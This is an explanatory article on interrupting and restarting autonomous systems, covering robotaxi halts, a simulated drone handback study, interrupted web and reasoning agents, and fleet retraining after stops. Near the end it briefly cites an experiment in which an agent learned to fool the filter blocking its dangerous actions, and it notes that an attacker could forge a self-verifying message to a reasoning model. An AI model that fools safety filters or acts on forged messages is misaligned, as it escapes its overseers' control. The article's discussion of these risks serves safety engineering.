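The world around a unit changes while it stands still. Someone may have walked up to a stopped car, or police may have blocked its planned route by closing the next street. If a person or a safety system has steered the unit in the meantime, its memory also contains the results of actions its own software did not choose. A car can't start afresh as an office program can. As Waymo's head of onboard software said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), physical AI has no "reboot or reload or refresh".

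An operator can return partial control to a unit, letting it make a short move without resuming its trip. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo braked but still hit a student who was crossing the road. The car stopped in its lane, and the student got up and walked to the kerb. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car out of the lane to the kerb, where it waited for the police, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

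### A drone that loses control for a second or two

Conrad and colleagues studied handback with one simulated drone. It crosses a flat square 20 metres wide at a constant 1.5 metres a second and can control only how sharply it turns. Ten other aircraft fly around it and sometimes change direction at random. The drone receives data on at most the three nearest, which are often a few tenths of a second old or missing. It can sense its destination for half a second at a time, with four-second gaps in between. A mission fails if the drone hits another aircraft or runs out of time.

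The drone therefore needs a memory. Its software is a recurrent neural network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next and updates it with every observation. A network without memory succeeded in about 10% of missions with three other aircraft. The recurrent network succeeded in more than 75% at each level of traffic as the number of other aircraft rose to ten.

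During an override, one of five supervisors steers the drone.

| Supervisor | How it steers | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | By simple rules, with the same data as the drone | An onboard safety system |
| Oracular | Towards the destination, with exact knowledge of the traffic | A ground-based safety system |
| Max-separation | Away from the nearest aircraft, ignoring the destination | A cautious remote pilot |
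| Antagonistic | Away from the destination and towards other aircraft, just short of a collision | An attacker |
| Hold-heading | Straight on | A lost link |

The drone had encountered the first four in training, but not hold-heading. In the main test, an override began 10 or 14 seconds into the flight and lasted one or two seconds. The researchers paired each interrupted flight with one that had the same start and random traffic but no override, and they flew 500 pairs for each combination. They left out flights with a collision during the override or in the next 1.5 seconds, because the supervisor might have caused the collision.

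The antagonistic supervisor did the most damage. The interrupted drone failed while its uninterrupted twin succeeded in 25% of pairs with a one-second override and 30% with a two-second one. The rate was 23% when the override made the drone fly straight on for two seconds, and about 18% even with the cautious max-separation supervisor. The oracular supervisor did the least harm. These rates overstate the net harm because they leave out any missions that an override saved.

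In a separate test, a long override did more harm than several short ones. One two-second override spoiled 48% of missions, two of one second spoiled 37%, and four of half a second spoiled 30%. Three one-second overrides spoiled only 35%, although they lasted longer in total than the single two-second one. The short periods of normal flight between overrides may have let the drone's memory recover. This suggests ending an override as soon as the danger has passed, though not while the drone is still in danger.

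### What the memory loses

Conrad and colleagues tested what the hidden state contains by fitting linear formulas that estimate quantities such as the drone's position from it. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate. In uninterrupted flights, the estimates scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position and 0.91 for its next action. The drone's surroundings one second earlier were nearly as easy to estimate as its present surroundings.

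After an override, the scores fell most for past quantities and for the next action. Estimates of the present suffered less, since new observations soon replace what the memory has lost. The override caused 39% of missions to fail in the quarter of flights with the smallest memory loss, compared with 54% in the quarter with the largest. The link between memory loss and failure remained after the researchers allowed for how far the override had moved the drone and how close the nearest aircraft was.

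They then tested the effect of memory alone by copying an interrupted drone's hidden state into its uninterrupted twin at the moment of handback, leaving the twin's position and observations unchanged. The rate of later collisions rose by 4.6%, presumably meaning percentage points. If so, altered memory alone could explain perhaps a third of the 15% collision rate in the main test, although the two tests differed in timing. Much of the rest probably comes from where the override left the drone.

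The effect lasts because memory and flight path influence each other. When the researchers gave an interrupted drone and its twin identical observations, the difference between their memories faded. In real flight, the altered memory makes the drone turn differently, the turn changes what it observes, and those observations enter its memory.

Erasing a drone's memory when control was returned to it made collisions more frequent. A drone that has just lost its record of the destination may fly for four seconds, or 6 metres, before it can sense the destination again. Freezing or blanking the drone's observations during the override did not reliably help either.

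### Recording that someone else was steering

Conrad and colleagues propose three designs that keep the memory but also give the network the turn it last proposed and a marker showing whether a supervisor replaced it. The dual-feature design processes this information separately from the observations, then stores both in one memory. The dual-memory design keeps a separate memory for interruptions and combines the two only when it chooses a turn. The gated design uses the interruption information to strengthen or weaken parts of each observation before storing it.

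When a supervisor is steering, the training method gives the network's own proposal no credit or blame for the result. Those steps still train the memory and the estimates of future reward, whereas the rule for many separate learners discards interrupted steps. The ordinary recurrent network was trained with the same interruptions, so extra practice does not explain the new designs' advantage.

The new designs cut collisions after handback by up to 74%, from 15% of pairs with the ordinary network to between 4% and 6%. They cut missions lost to an override by up to 69%, from 23% to between 7% and 14%. None of the designs performed worse than the ordinary network in uninterrupted flight.

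In a more realistic test, the supervisor took over when another aircraft came within 2 metres and handed back control once all were more than 3 metres away. When the supervisor intervened only some of the time, the ordinary network lost 47% of missions and the new designs lost 24% to 38%. When it intervened every time, the dual-feature design lost 24% and the gated one 29%. The dual-memory design, which keeps interruptions in a separate memory, did worst of the three at 47%, little better than the ordinary network. When a human operator interrupted 40 flights of each design, losses fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

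These results come from one controlled drone in a two-dimensional simulation, and the human test had only one participant. The other aircraft don't respond to the drone, and Conrad and colleagues leave groups of learning drones to future work. When a hundred drones resume together, each will also meet neighbours with altered memories. The simulated drone can never stop, whereas a halted robotaxi can watch the road for several seconds before it moves, so the results apply more directly to overriding a moving unit than to halting one.

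### Language models interrupted in the middle of a task

AI agents that carry out tasks on websites can also work from outdated information when their instructions change. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) took 165 tasks on websites such as a shop, a forum and a map, and rewrote them so that the first instructions were incomplete, wrong or too specific. The agent received an addition, correction or retraction about 60% of the way through the task. It kept its progress, and the website stayed as the agent had left it.

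Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed about 55% of tasks after a late addition, and Mistral Large 3 completed about 23%. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the message. In another test, Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 5% with no follow-up message to 42% with three. The agents without messages never received all the information they needed, so this result does not show that interruptions help. To measure how much interruptions reduce success, one would have to compare interrupted agents with agents that had complete instructions from the start.

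The addition did hurt performance on a few tasks. With it, Opus 4.5 failed one of the 22 tasks it had solved without it, and Mistral Large 3 failed five of 14. All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added a starting point. In the unsuccessful run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and compared the wrong journeys. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated both routes before answering. A robotaxi could make the same mistake by downloading a new list of closed streets but keeping the route it had calculated from the old list.

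In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted models that reason in writing before they answer. The interruptions came between 10% and 90% of the way through the models' reasoning on maths and programming problems.

| Interruption | Typical failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| End the reasoning now | "Leakage": the reasoning continues inside the answer | Answers ten times as long |
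| Answer faster | "Panic": the reasoning breaks off almost at once, with a wrong answer | Accuracy down by up to 30% |
| The problem has changed | "Self-doubt": the model questions the change and works on the old problem | Accuracy down by up to 60% |

Late changes to the problem did the most harm. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying it had verified the update removed the loss on the easier maths problems and reduced it on harder ones. With it, continuing from the interrupted reasoning usually took less computation than starting again. But the model had not verified anything, and an attacker could add the same sentence to a forged message, so a fleet would have to check the sender's signature before the message reaches such a model.

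Wu and colleagues mainly tested models that anyone can download, because companies that sell access to their models generally don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. They also interrupted the models only once per problem. A longer task with several changes could be harder, though an agent that can look at a website or a street may notice its own mistake.

### How fleets learn from the road

The drone and the language models did not learn during these tests, so an interruption could affect only the task in progress. An interruption can have a lasting effect only if it enters the data that engineers use for training. In robotaxi fleets this seems to happen centrally.

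Waymo trains large models that could not run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the software learns partly in simulation, through rewards and penalties for its actions. An automated critic also finds poor driving in the fleet's recordings, and Waymo generates better responses to the same situations for training. The new version must pass tests in simulation and a safety review before release. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same cycle and adds that feedback from riders and communities helps identify problems.

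Neither document describes a car that changes its own driving software between releases. Lessons from one car seem to reach the others through a later release. Waymo (2023) has described this as an ability to "learn from road events across the entire fleet". Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving from a large collection of driving clips. It covers Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise, not the company's robotaxis.

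A remote stop can enter the recordings used to train a driving model without anyone noticing. EMMA, a research model that Waymo does not use in its robotaxis, learned to predict a car's future positions from its camera images and a route instruction. The car's later positions in the recording provide the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data, according to AI Engineer, a conference organiser. If staff had halted the car remotely, the correct answer would be to stop, although nothing in the images explained why.

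Suppose a training set contains 10,000 approaches to a green light, and a fleet-wide halt stopped the car in 300 of them. A model that imitates the recordings faithfully will stop at about 3% of green lights. Engineers can remove those 300 approaches, but only if the log records who stopped the car. Waymo's critic might flag such stops as poor driving and replace them with better examples. Waymo's two documents don't mention stops ordered by staff or police, so it is unclear how the company treats them.

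Tesla appears to ask drivers why they took over. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now Forces Intervention Feedback*, a post on a car accessory shop's blog, reports that drivers must classify each takeover, for example as a matter of comfort, safety or navigation, and that their answers feed into training. The blog is weak evidence of how Tesla trains its software, but the categories make sense because drivers also take over for reasons other than driving errors, such as stopping at a bakery. Some owners object that the question appears just when they need to watch the road.

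### When a stop is a correction

Safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions not affect what an agent learns, conflicts with learning from human corrections. Whether an agent should learn from an interruption depends on why someone intervened.

Waymo had both kinds of problem in the winter of 2025–26, with the school-bus incidents in Austin and the power cut in San Francisco (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). If staff had halted a car as it began to drive around a school bus, the car's own error would have caused the halt, and engineers should use it to change the software. On the afternoon of the power cut, Waymo called some cars back because its depots had no electricity, although the cars had made no driving error. If the software were trained to treat that recall as a correction, it might start to avoid the streets where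 the cars happened to be.

Engineers can ask whether staff would still have stopped the car if it had driven perfectly. If so, the software should ignore the stop. Otherwise, the stop is evidence about the driving, though a nervous supervisor may also stop a car that was about to do the right thing. Some cases are mixed, as in San Francisco, where the dark traffic lights were an outside event but the cars' requests for confirmation followed from Waymo's own design. It was sensible to disregard the power cut and change the rule for requesting help, which Waymo did.

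Even when a correction is justified, the unit should learn from it about its driving, not about its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool the filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions. They also warn that if a supervisor keeps a car on the road during training but will be absent later, the car must not learn to depend on that help.

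Engineers can reduce both risks by training the software on the mistake but not on the halt. In the school-bus case, they would mark driving around the bus as wrong and leave the halt out of the training data. The software would then learn to wait for the bus whether or not anyone was watching, and it would gain nothing by avoiding supervision. The two demands no longer conflict, because the correction changes how the software values an action and the interruption does not.

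Central training makes this separation practical, since engineers can examine a stop for days before they use it to update any car. A unit that learns on the spot would need to receive the reason with the halt. The backend could send the reason, but a police officer who stops a car by hand may have no way to do so.

### Restarting a fleet

Suppose the operator has halted the 3,000 robotaxis that misread temporary traffic lights, and release 42 is ready to correct the fault. Before restarting them, the operator lists each car's position and condition. A car that has lost contact stays out of the restart until someone finds it. Every order should carry a serial number, so that a car ignores a halt that was issued before the restart order but arrives after it.

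Next, each car reports its versions of the driving software, the maps and the list of closed streets. A car that still runs release 41 has to stay where it is, unless it blocks traffic and a crew moves it.

Each remaining car then needs to determine its position again, discard its old predictions about other road users and watch the street for perhaps ten seconds. It should keep information that is still valid, such as whether a passenger is on board or a sensor is damaged. It then plans a new route from where it stands instead of resuming the old one. If the car may have hit someone before it stopped, a person should look around and underneath it before it moves.

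The cars should resume in groups, partly to protect the remote staff from a surge of requests. If all 3,000 restart at once and each sends one request that takes 30 seconds to answer, a team of 20 will need 75 minutes to answer them all, and many cars may wait in traffic. If the operator releases 30 cars a minute, the team is busy only three quarters of the time. The restart takes 100 minutes, but hardly any car waits for an answer once it starts moving.

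Cars blocking a junction should move first, and only as far as the nearest parking space. The operator can then send out 100 cars and watch them for half an hour, as in a staged release, before it restarts the rest. A district where the cause of the halt persists can stay closed, as the areas without power did when Waymo resumed service in San Francisco. Each car should drive without passengers for its first few minutes, so that nobody is stranded if it stops again.
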